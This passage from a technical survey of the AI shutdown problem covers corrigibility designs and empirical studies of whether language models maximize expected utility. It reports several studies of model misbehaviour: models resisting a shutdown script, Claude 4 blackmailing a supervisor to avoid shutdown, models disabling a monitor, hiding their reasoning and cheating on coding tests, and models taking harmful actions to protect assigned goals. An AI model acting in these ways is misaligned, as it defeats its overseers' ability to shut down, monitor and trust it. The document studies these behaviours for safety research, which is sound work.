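Here the human has incomplete preferences, whereas in Thornley's design the agent has them. If she must choose between two options she can't rank, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and the robot will mistake this for error. As in the off-switch game, a robot that thinks she makes too many errors has no reason to ask her. Letting her answer that she can't compare the options removes this source of apparent error.

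Benavoli and colleagues use non-Archimedean utilities to handle shutdown commands. They assume that the human's preferences about shutdown are independent of her preferences about the task, so her utility is the sum of a shutdown term and a task term. The shutdown term must depend on what she says, because she prefers shutdown after ordering it and otherwise prefers the robot to keep running. They admit that this simple rule is hard to learn from data about people's preferences. They make the shutdown term infinitely larger than the task term so that a valuable task can't outweigh a command.

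If a task's value is limited and the robot knows for certain whether an action would evade the command, a large enough finite term gives the same result as an infinite one. The case for infinite utilities therefore depends on tasks of unlimited value or on uncertainty about whether an action would evade the command. Under that uncertainty, a strict ranking can stop the robot from doing anything useful.

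### Rewriting a goal so that it accepts updates

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation*, first released in October 2025, takes almost any goal and constructs a version that accepts changes, including shutdown. The agent first gains the ability to refuse updates at no cost, so it has no reason to spend anything on preventing people from sending them. Its reward for an action is then the long-term value that the original goal would give that action if the agent refused all updates. It receives this reward whether or not it actually refuses, plus a small bonus δ if it chooses to accept:

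*R*(*s*, *a*, refuse) = *Q*(*s*, *a*, refuse)

*R*(*s*, *a*, accept) = *Q*(*s*, *a*, refuse) + δ

*Q* is the expected discounted reward under the original goal after action *a* in state *s*. The agent ignores all rewards after the current step, so it gains nothing by preserving its goal for later. It can still plan for the long term, because *Q* includes future rewards under the original goal.

Suppose a robot is heading for a target worth 10. On the direct route, there is a 50% chance that people will signal it to shut down. It could instead make a detour, at a cost of 1, to press a button that blocks these signals. With δ = 0.1, the values are:

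| Action | Original goal | Rewritten goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse signals | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept signals | 5 | 10.1 |
| Detour, refuse signals | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept signals | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the robot takes the direct route and refuses to shut down. If its programmers simply forbid it to refuse, it takes the detour. Under the rewritten goal, it takes the direct route and accepts shutdown.

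Hudson claims that the transformation meets the first, second, third and fifth of the 2015 conditions. The robot has no reason to cause a shutdown, because it earns the bonus for being willing to accept a signal even if none comes. It also has no reason to manage the news by arranging a shutdown after bad luck. This would add nothing to its reward, because *Q* is calculated as if the robot refuses every update.

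An extension covers the fourth condition by penalizing actions that create incorrigible agents. Developers must list those actions, and Hudson leaves open how to define them in general.

Hudson's theorem applies to goals that don't include their own preservation. It also assumes that the effects of an action don't depend on which goal the agent has, which is similar to Demski and colleagues' fairness assumption. Under these conditions, until someone requests an update, the agent does as well by the original goal as an unmodified agent would.

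The protection covers only the channels that developers designate. An agent may still resist people who cut its power through another channel, and in one of Hudson's experiments the intended behaviour includes disabling an undesignated shutdown signal. Blocking a designated channel must also have some disadvantage for the agent. If blocking it brings even a small benefit, the agent, like Holtman's, will block it, because its reward is calculated as if it would refuse the signal anyway.

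### Experiments with rewritten goals

Hudson tested the method on simulated agents that had to cross a tile with a 90% chance of sending a shutdown signal. Across 64 training runs, agents with the rewritten goal accepted shutdown in 89% of tests in one version of the environment and 92% in another. Agents trained in other ways accepted it less than 10% of the time. Those that couldn't refuse signals instead pressed a button that blocked them, in 63% of tests in the first version and 80% in the second.

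In another experiment, agents picked fruit and could receive an update that changed which fruit they wanted. A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well as the transformation, but agents trained with it sometimes ignored nearby ripe fruit to trigger an update.

The August 2026 revision also describes an experiment with the language models Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Their coding tasks had tests that they could pass only by cheating, and the prompt warned that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When instructed to pass the tests and told that they could disable the monitor, the models disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the rewritten goal, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

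The models still cheated about 92% of the time, as expected, because the transformation keeps the original goal and removes only the reason to avoid shutdown. The experiment tests whether models follow the rewritten goal when it is described in a prompt. Hudson expects training models on this goal to make the behaviour more robust but has not yet tested this with language models.

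## How far language models fit the expected-utility model, 2025–2026

The theorems so far are mostly about agents that exist only on paper or in small simulations. The most capable AI systems in use are language models, which developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and complete tasks. Developers don't write a utility function into these models, so the question is whether the models' choices match those of some expected-utility maximizer, and whether the match improves as the models become more capable.

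A language model would fit the expected-utility model completely if one utility function and one set of probabilities accounted for everything it does. Researchers have tested narrower claims about how language models rank outcomes, place bets, work through long tasks and respond to shutdown. Most of these tests don't include the newest models.

### Ranking possible worlds

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question and swapped the order of the options to estimate how often a model would choose one outcome over the other.

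They then fitted a utility function that allows for inconsistent answers. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the model should choose *x* over *y* with probability

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

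Larger models fitted this description better. They were more decisive, and the largest ones had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1% of randomly sampled triples of outcomes. Larger models' utilities for lotteries also came closer to the expected utility of the prizes, even when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning.

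The results from Mazeika and colleagues are the best evidence for a global match, because one utility function covers outcomes involving things as different as parrots and property rights. The evidence for completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of complete preferences, but their prompt forced a choice, so a model could not leave two outcomes unranked. If a model answers "A" half the time, the test can't distinguish indifference from a missing ranking.

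The models' choices also fit their estimated utilities less closely outside the A-or-B format. The researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and checked whether each model named the option with its highest fitted utility. The largest models named that option just over 60% of the time. That could be approximate maximization, but the figure doesn't measure how much worse the models' other answers were.

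Another result counts against a single utility function across time. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, its choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward *n* months away is worth 1/(1 + *kn*) of its immediate value. With *k* = 0.1, $1,500 in six months is worth about $938, less than $1,000 now. If both payments are delayed by a year, they are worth about $455 and $536, so the larger one is worth more. An agent that always discounts from the present in this way will plan to wait for the $1,500, then change its mind when the year is up. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. All 23 models tested date from early 2025 or before.

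### Whether preferred outcomes motivate better work

A model's ranking of outcomes could be consistent without affecting anything else the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the ranking exercise with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were either policies or numbers of lives saved among followers of a religion, members of a species or citizens of a country. Fitted utilities predicted choices not used in the fitting with a mean accuracy of 94.4%, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic.

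Each function was fitted to one model on one topic. This accuracy therefore shows that a model's preferences are coherent within a topic, but not that the model has a consistent rate of exchange between, say, a tax policy and the lives of animals.

Next, they had the models write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two pieces of work without knowing which was which. The researchers ran the same comparison with other changes to the prompt:

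| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Added plea to make an effort | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome instead of no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The plea for effort had a large effect, so the models could do better work than they did by default, and the judges could recognize it. A maximizer of the fitted utilities would have used that spare ability when a preferred outcome depended on it. The models may not have tried harder because they treated the sponsor as fictional, but the harmful outcomes were no more real and still lowered the quality of the work.

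Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices in such questionnaires aren't evidence that the preferences affect behaviour elsewhere. They cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences showed up in their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A function that scores how well the model follows its instructions might describe the writing better. The model would then fit one function when ranking outcomes and another when writing, which is local maximization. The seven models don't include the strongest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

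### One belief behind many decisions

The expected-utility model also requires an agent to use the same probability for an event in every decision that depends on that event. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether nine models do this, using 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would score higher. They answered 16 questions about each case, giving a probability for some and a decision for others.

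If all 16 answers depend on a single degree of belief, an observer should be able to infer it from some of the answers and predict the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

Some questions described the same decision in three ways. A model might be told to act if the probability of disease was above one third, told that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or told to act if it would accept a bet that paid 2 for a win and lost 1 otherwise. Each version sets the threshold at one third. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the two strongest models in the study, came close to that threshold in all three. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting when the question was framed as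 a bet.

Smolin and Wilder's results support approximate maximization in single decisions. Because the prompts supplied the payoffs, the study tested whether a model can apply a utility function it is given, not whether it has one of its own. Beliefs also differed between runs of the same model. In a further test of Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, about half the variation in the probabilities stated for a case depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to write first. Two copies of a model can therefore maximize the same utility function and still act differently. The study included recent models but not the newest.

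A model can also maximize expected utility and still do badly because its probabilities are wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that each model could complete half of them. A model that puts its chance of success at 70% expects to make 40 cents per contract, but it will break even on average if it accepts them all.

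Barkan and colleagues found that all the models they tested were overconfident and remained so after failing repeatedly. But the models' decisions to accept or decline were consistent with maximizing expected utility given their own overconfident estimates. The researchers inferred each model's utility function from the same decisions, which makes a good fit easier. They turned off extended reasoning for this experiment, and the newest models they tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The result supports approximate maximization in one kind of task.

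### Attitudes to risk across model generations

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured the guaranteed amount of money or tokens that a model would accept in place of a gamble. In the basic test, the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing with equal chances, for an average of 10. The guaranteed amount rose one token at a time, so a model that maximizes expected tokens would switch from the gamble to the guaranteed amount between 9 and 10 tokens, at about 9.5.

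OpenAI's full-size models moved towards this figure, with switching points of 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Newer models' answers also varied less when the researchers changed the wording or order of the options. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that both trends occur because newer models calculate the average payoff, which is the same however the question is phrased. In support of this, they found that older models came closer to the average when the format made the calculation easier, for instance by letting them write out their reasoning.

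Claude Opus 5 was an exception. Its switching point moved by up to 1.46 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or separately, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 didn't move at all. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but its figures measure spread, so higher means less stable.)

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both became more risk-averse as the stakes rose. With gambles worth $10 on average, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral. At $10 million, it would accept a sure amount about 8% below the average payoff instead of the gamble. For Claude Sonnet 5, this discount grew from 10% to 24% over the same range.

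An agent can be risk-averse and still maximize expected utility, as Bernoulli's lottery ticket illustrates. These gambles paid either half or one and a half times the average payoff, with equal chances. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of the payoff would accept a sure payment about 13% below the average instead, whatever the stakes. A discount that grows with the stakes is consistent with a utility function of a different shape, but not with the simpler idea that these models always maximize expected money.

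The switching point could also depend on who would receive the tokens:

| Model | Itself | A human | Another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Five of the nine models in this test chose differently for different recipients, and all five were at least as cautious for a human as for any other recipient. A single utility function could account for this by including the recipient in the outcome. But a function fitted to Kimi K3's choices for itself would badly mispredict its choices for a person.

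Realistic scenarios also affected the models' choices. When a bad result would trigger a stated disaster, such as the closure of a bridge, models consistently avoided the risk, even if the gamble had the higher average outcome. When a bad result only meant less of something, such as revenue, and the models were cautious, their choices shifted more with small changes in wording. A model can therefore choose consistently by following a fixed rule that does not depend on averages.

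The results suggest that language models come close to maximizing expected utility in simple gambles and maximize locally across settings. All the gambles had even odds, so the tests couldn't detect the pattern Allais found, in which people's choices change as probabilities approach certainty. In this work, which comes closest to covering the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 was even more averse to risk than Opus 5 and very often refused to choose, so greater capability doesn't automatically move models towards risk neutrality.

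### The same game in different units

An expected-utility maximizer's choices don't depend on the scale of its utilities. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two copies of a model played ten rounds. In each round, each copy received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected, while a lone defector received 0 and a lone cooperator 10. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. They ran 10,000 games with five models in five languages.

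Changing the scale substantially changed how often the models cooperated, often in opposite directions for different models. It also changed the effect of telling a model that it was selfish or cooperative. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish. At larger scales, the Claude and Gemini models instead cooperated more if the prompt called them cooperative.

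Han and colleagues point out that, in theory, scaling the penalties leaves behavior unchanged only if the agent cares about nothing else. Suppose a player also considers betraying a cooperative partner as bad as a penalty of 1. In a single round with the original penalties, betrayal saves 2, so the player defects. Dividing the penalties by ten reduces that saving to 0.2, so the player cooperates. A maximizer with such a concern could only respond to larger penalties by cooperating less, so this concern alone can't explain why some models cooperated more and others less.

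The simplest reading is that these models don't even approximately maximize the stated payoffs across scales, although each model's choices might fit some function at a particular scale. The comparison between languages is less reliable, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts stated penalties but told the model to maximize a reward. Three of the five models were small versions (GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite). The other two were Grok 4.20 and Qwen3 235B, and none was among the newest.

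### Training models to apply a utility function

Developers could also train models to be coherent. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, did this with six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. They used decisions from 20 areas, such as whether to offer support to a student who may drop out. Suppose unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000. Offering support then has the lower expected cost if the chance of dropping out is above

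100 / (100 + 1,000) ≈ 9.1%

Before training, the models did poorly even on problems this simple. Their actions were often inconsistent with probabilities they had just stated. They also changed their probabilities when the costs appeared, although the costs provide no evidence about what the student will do.

Yamin and colleagues trained each model to keep the probability it had given before seeing any costs, and to choose the action that maximized expected utility under that probability. This made the models substantially more coherent without requiring them to learn better probabilities, and the improvement often carried over to unfamiliar subjects and new ways of describing the costs.

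In a second task, the researchers left out one or both costs and trained the models to name what was missing and decline to choose. Models with this training recognized incomplete problems but made worse decisions on complete ones. For five of the six models, combining two specialists worked best: one checked whether the information was complete, and the other made the decision.

The training taught models to apply whatever utility function a prompt supplies, which is a local skill. An agent with its own global utility function wouldn't need to be given the missing cost, because it could use how much it cared about the student. The experiment therefore shows that developers can improve coherence within a task without giving a model overall goals. The method was meant to improve models small enough to run locally, and the experiment didn't include the newest models.

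### Errors on long tasks

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to depart from a plan. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether models that fail look as if they are pursuing a wrong goal or behaving randomly. They gave the same task to a model at least 30 times in most experiments and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0 for a model that always picks the same wrong answer, because all of the error is bias, and closer to 1 for a model that picks a different answer each time, because most of the error is variance.

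In tests on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This wasn't only because harder problems take longer. On the same science question, answers that followed more reasoning than usual were more incoherent, although they were about as accurate as the others.

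Model size had a mixed effect on consistency. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions consistency stayed the same or fell. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate an algorithm that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models got closer to that point, but their bias (systematic error) fell faster than their variance (inconsistent error), so they may have learned what to aim for sooner than how to reach it reliably.

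Incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even as the model's behaviour becomes less random. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 30 and a variance of 10, and a larger one has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 6. Incoherence rises from 25% to 60%, although the larger model has less of both kinds of error and is closer to a perfect maximizer by any ordinary standard.

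Variable answers don't imply variable goals. A perfect maximizer that considers two answers equally likely to be right can choose either, so its errors may look random. The tasks Hägele and colleagues used also gave models little opportunity to show a consistent wrong goal, because the correct answers were clear. The researchers acknowledge that if training rewards the wrong thing, systematic error could come to dominate as models improve.

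They also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Almost none of the ways a system could develop from one step to the next consistently optimize a fixed objective, so turning a language model into an optimizer should take considerable effort. But training doesn't select systems at random, and rewarding results on long tasks may turn a model into an optimizer.

The experiments indicate that approximate maximization gets worse over long tasks unless something corrects the errors. With o4-mini, averaging several attempts reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts but left the bias unchanged. Averaging is rarely possible when a model acts in the world, because it can't undo one attempt before making the next. All the models tested date from 2025, so it remains open whether training on longer tasks has since changed the pattern.

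### Resisting shutdown

For corrigibility, the important question is whether models protect themselves and their goals. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about futures in which the models' preferences had reversed. Larger models preferred these futures less when the reversal affected a strong preference. The researchers note that this doesn't mean current models actively resist changes.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* recounts experiments in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested how models behave when faced with shutdown. Thirteen models solved maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they learned that running the command again would start a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

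Clearer instructions removed most of this resistance. When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown, the resistance rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the prompt added that shutdown came first even if it interrupted the task, and 2% when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

In a follow-up, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team eliminated resistance to shutdown in three leading models by telling them that continuing to request tasks was how to shut themselves down. Resistance also disappeared when they told each model that the purpose of the shutdown was to wipe it and replace it with a more capable one.

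Omohundro's chess robot would disable its off switch whatever its operators said, because their instructions don't affect how many games it wins. These models, however, changed their behaviour when the instructions changed. A model with the goal of surviving should have resisted most when it faced being wiped. A model whose only goal was to get the problems solved, by itself or another machine, might accept a stronger replacement.

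The results therefore fit local maximization of a goal from the prompt, but they don't support a global goal of staying on. Thorstad cautions that this was one task in which continuing did no serious harm, and that only Grok 4 kept resisting after a plain instruction to comply. Compliance on maths problems is also little evidence about tasks where the stakes for the model are higher. None of the models he names is among the newest.

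### Doing harm to protect an assigned goal

In a different experiment, Claude 4 read fictional emails and inferred that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) examines what determines a model's choice in such cases, where it must either do something harmful or lose a goal it was assigned.

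They had a single model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, compare pairs of goals by importance and pairs of harms by severity. One scale for goals and one for harms matched the direction of the model's preference in 99% of the pairs of goals and 98% of the pairs of harms. They then combined goals with harms and measured the model's preference from the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers.

The sum of the effects of the goal's importance and the harm's severity explained over half the variation in held-out cases. The effects add in log-odds, so a more important goal raises the log-odds of doing the harm by the same amount whatever the harm is. For example, if a more important goal adds 1.5 to log-odds of −1, the probability that the model does the harm rises from about 27% to about 62%.

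This resembles how an agent would choose if it subtracted the disutility of a harm from the value of a goal, with some randomness. It is evidence of approximate utility maximization in this kind of conflict, though much of the variation remains unexplained. The evidence also applies only to this setting, because the prompt assigned the goal.

Jaipersaud and Creager also compared ways of presenting the same conflict. Adding a fictional setting made the model more likely to refuse, but the ranking of conflicts by how likely they were to lead to harm stayed largely the same. Having the model act through a software tool raised the rate of harm compared with a written reply. Making it discover the conflict, for instance by reading through a mailbox, lowered the rate.

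That lower rate is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the low rates in the multi-step experiments came from runs in which the model never reached a decision. A model that reaches a decision in 20% of runs and chooses harm in half of those does harm in 10% of runs. A model that always reaches a decision and chooses harm in 10% of runs has the same overall rate, but the first model would become far more dangerous if it got better at finding the relevant emails.

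Qwen2.5's one-word choice between harm and refusal almost perfectly predicted the action it then took with a tool. Zhou and Ackerman found no such link between preferred outcomes and the quality of writing. The findings are compatible because the tool carries out the choice the model has just made, whereas writing a better essay would require the preference to influence a different activity. Qwen2.5 is several generations old, and the experiment did not test whether newer models weigh goals against harms in the same way.

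## What each result needs: maximizing approximately and maximizing locally

Language models seem to maximize expected utility only approximately and within particular tasks, but most theorems in agent foundations assume an agent that maximizes exactly and has one utility function for everything. Redoing the arithmetic in the earlier examples indicates how much of each result still holds for agents that don't meet these assumptions.

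An agent that maximizes approximately may take any option whose expected utility is within ε of the best. Its choice depends on *G*, the expected utility of the unsafe option minus that of the best safe one. If *G* is above ε, the agent will take the unsafe option. If *G* is below −ε, it will not. In between, it may do either. So a theorem that predicts misbehaviour still holds when *G* is above ε, but a safety guarantee holds only if the best safe option is better by more than ε.

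### A margin of error in the shutdown problem

In the 2015 model of Soares and colleagues, the agent's default action is worth 5 + 0.5*c* and a reassuring lie is worth 8.1 + 0.1*c*, where *c* is the utility of shutting down. The gain from lying is therefore 3.1 − 0.4*c*, which is 0.3 when *c* is 7 and 3.1 when *c* is 0. A perfect maximizer lies in both cases, but an agent that accepts any action within 0.5 of the best is sure to lie only when *c* is 0.

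In the notation of Theorem 1, the agent is sure to lie whenever *c* is below

*v* − (*p*χ + ε)/δ

which is 9 − (0.5 + 0.5)/0.4 = 6.5 here, down from 7.75. The tolerance matters most when manipulation barely changes the odds of a press, because ε is divided by δ. If lying moved the odds by only 0.01, a tolerance of 0.5 would lower the threshold by 50.

The same tolerance, however, removes the safe range. A perfect maximizer neither lies nor provokes a press if *c* is between 7.75 and 10.25. An agent with a tolerance of 0.5 is guaranteed not to lie only if *c* is above 9, and guaranteed not to provoke a press only if *c* is below 9, so no value guarantees both. At the value Soares and colleagues suggest, which is 10 in this example, provoking a press is only 0.1 worse than the default, so the agent may do it.

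A Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses better options more often but not always, similarly lacks a sharp threshold. If its only options are the default and the lie, and β = 1, it lies 96% of the time when *c* is 0, 57% when *c* is 7, and 43% when *c* is 8.5, a value at which a perfect maximizer would never lie.

Whether a tolerance lets Omohundro's chess robot leave its off switch alone depends on whether the tolerance is a fixed number of wins or a percentage. Disabling the switch raised the robot's expected wins from 900 to 970, so a robot with a tolerance of 100 wins might leave it alone. If the robot could win 10,000 games instead of 1,000, the gain would be 880, far more than the tolerance. A robot that accepts anything within 10% of the best might leave the switch alone however many games are at stake, because cutting the chance of shutdown from 10% to 1% never makes leaving it alone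 more than 10% worse than disabling it. If the chance of shutdown were 50%, this robot would also be sure to resist.

### How much room each safe design leaves

Utility indifference leaves no room for error, because it relies on compensation for a press that Carey and Everitt describe as "finely tuned". Suppose the compensation is too high by 0.5. Every action then gains 0.5 times its chance of leading to a press, so a perfect maximizer will raise that chance by 0.4 whenever doing so loses it less than 0.2 of normal utility. If the compensation is too low, the maximizer will prevent presses instead.

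A small error in the correction creates only a small incentive to interfere with the button, and an agent with a tolerance of 0.5 might not act on this one. But the agent might interfere even if the correction were perfect, because indifference only removes its reason to interfere. Nothing in the design makes interference worse than the default, except the effort involved.

Other designs still work with a larger tolerance. In the off-switch game, the robot that was unsure of its plan gained 6 by waiting for the human, so it waits with any tolerance below 6. The confident robot gained only 0.2, so with a tolerance of 0.5 it might act without her. Across a short and a long life, Thornley's paperclip-maker scored a total of 4 for allowing shutdown and 2 for resisting, so it allows shutdown with any tolerance below 2. If resisting lost it a tenth of a paperclip instead of one, it could resist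 with a much smaller tolerance.

Hudson's rewritten goal is easier to adjust. Raising the bonus for accepting updates from 0.1 to 5 would make refusal clearly worse without changing how the agent ranks its other actions. A larger bonus wouldn't help against an agent that accepts updates but blocks the signal that carries them, because the loss from blocking depends on the effort of blocking, not the bonus. Nayebi's ranked objectives have an explicit bound for imperfect agents, but it weakens over several rounds.

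### Small errors in an agent that can rewrite itself

Everitt and colleagues proved that a perfect maximizer with the right way of valuing the future never rewrites itself into something worse. One might expect a nearly perfect one to get only slightly worse. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that this is false. They keep Everitt and colleagues' model, with utilities between 0 and 1 at each step, but allow the agent's choice to fall short of the best by up to ε. By step *t*, the expected future utility it has lost can be as large as

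min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ))

where γ is the discount factor and 1/(1 − γ) is the most utility there is to lose.

This holds because the agent, when making its first choice, discounts any loss at step *t* by a factor of γ^(*t*−1), and the discounted loss can't exceed ε.

The greenhouse agent discounts each day by 0.9 and keeps 80% of its plants healthy. Suppose its tolerance is 0.1, about 1% of what it expects to achieve. It could adopt a program today that tends the plants for 41 days and then neglects them for good, leaving 10% healthy. Measured from day 42, neglect lowers the discounted total from 8 to 1, a loss of 7. Measured from today, that loss is only 0.9⁴¹ × 7 ≈ 0.09, which is within the tolerance, so the agent may adopt the program. An agent with the same tolerance that couldn't rewrite itself would choose again on day 42, when the loss would be 7, and keep tending the plants.

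The bound grows from 0.1 on the first day to about 0.29 on day 11 and 2.4 on day 31. By day 45 it has reached the maximum of 10 and guarantees nothing. Heavier discounting ends the guarantee sooner, by day 6 with a factor of 0.5. The error can grow because the agent discounts later days. An agent that gave equal weight to every day of a fixed project would lose at most ε over the whole project.

The bound also applies only to the average, so it allows a disaster in a rare case. If there is a 1% chance of a frost warning tomorrow, the greenhouse agent could adopt a program that neglects the plants forever after such a warning, because the expected loss is only 0.01 × 0.9 × 7 = 0.063. A shutdown request could be a similarly rare event.

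In Tětek and colleagues' analysis, by contrast, a perfect maximizer whose utility function, beliefs or discount factor is slightly wrong does not get worse over time. It chooses the action it considers best, so it has no reason to adopt a program it considers worse. If the greenhouse agent's utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 a day, it loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, whether or not it can rewrite itself. If its probabilities are wrong by one percentage point, the limit is about 1.65.

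This guarantee also applies to ontological crises, since translating a goal into a new model can leave a utility function slightly wrong. It is useful only if the translation is good. De Blanc's map could give the wrong square in the corridor a utility of 1 instead of 0, and with an error that large, the guaranteed limit on the agent's loss is higher than the most it could lose anyway.

All of these are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will do so badly, and they suggest studying random errors next. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent. The greenhouse agent's tolerance could even help its developers, because it might agree today to let them replace its goal on day 42. The agreement would have to be binding, because if the agent were free to reconsider on day 42, it would face a loss of 7 and refuse.

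### Errors in tiling

The 2025 tiling theorem by Demski and colleagues assumed, among other things, that the agent expects the full value of its best plan before it knows what the plan is. The follow-up, a set of unreviewed notes called *Tiling Without Omniscience*, lets that expectation fall short by ε. The agent then never prefers rewriting itself to its best ordinary action by more than ε. The shortfall enters the proof at one point and doesn't grow in the remaining steps.

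The notes treat two other assumptions the same way, and the errors add up. If the three errors are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03, the agent's preference for rewriting itself is at most 0.06. Another theorem gives conditions under which an agent that learns from experience drives the average error to zero. The agent's estimates must track the rewards it receives, and its action in one situation must not be evidence about its action in another.

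These results don't contradict those of Tětek and colleagues. The notes limit how attractive a rewrite can look when the agent considers it, whereas Tětek and colleagues ask how bad things can get much later if the agent accepts a rewrite that looks almost as good as the best one. An agent that discounts the future could satisfy the limit in the notes and still deteriorate. To prevent this, the error would have to shrink faster than discounting enlarges it, and a guarantee about the average doesn't ensure that.

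None of this affects the Löbian obstacle, which doesn't involve utilities.

### An agent that values only its present task

Now suppose an agent maximizes exactly but cares only about its current task. It is translating a 100-page manual, and each page is worth 1 unit of utility. There is a 10% chance that its operators are about to switch it off. It could cut this chance to 1%, but doing so would lower its utility by 2.

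With ten pages left, resisting gains the agent (0.10 − 0.01) × 10 = 0.9, which is less than the 2 it gives up by resisting, so it leaves the switch alone. With all 100 pages left, resisting gains 9, so it resists. The break-even point is about 22 pages. Even if shutdown were otherwise certain, the agent would give up no more than the value of the remaining pages to prevent it. Once it has finished, it has no reason to resist if operators shut it down or retrain it.

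Local maximization therefore limits, but does not remove, the incentive that Omohundro described. It also makes the correction in utility indifference easier to calculate, because the designers need to estimate the value of only the rest of a manual rather than an open-ended future. The correction still has to be exact, and it changes with every page.

The drawback is that such an agent doesn't protect its good qualities either. It is indifferent to any change to its program that takes effect after the task, whether the change is an improvement or a sign error that makes the next version dangerous. It also has no reason to keep its off switch working for the next task.

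Longer tasks weaken the limit. An agent with a ten-year research project has about as much to lose from shutdown today as one with a permanent goal, even if it will care about nothing once the project ends. The loss depends on how much of its score the agent has yet to earn when someone wants to switch it off.

Memory can weaken or strengthen an agent's incentive to resist shutdown. If the agent saves its translation and another system will finish the work nine times out of ten, shutdown loses only one of the last ten pages on average. Resisting then gains 0.09 × 1 = 0.09. This assumes the agent cares about getting the manual translated, not about translating it itself. But memory also lets a goal persist across sessions, which turns many short tasks into a long one. If developers train an agent to maximize its total score over all the tasks it remembers, it isn't a local maximizer.

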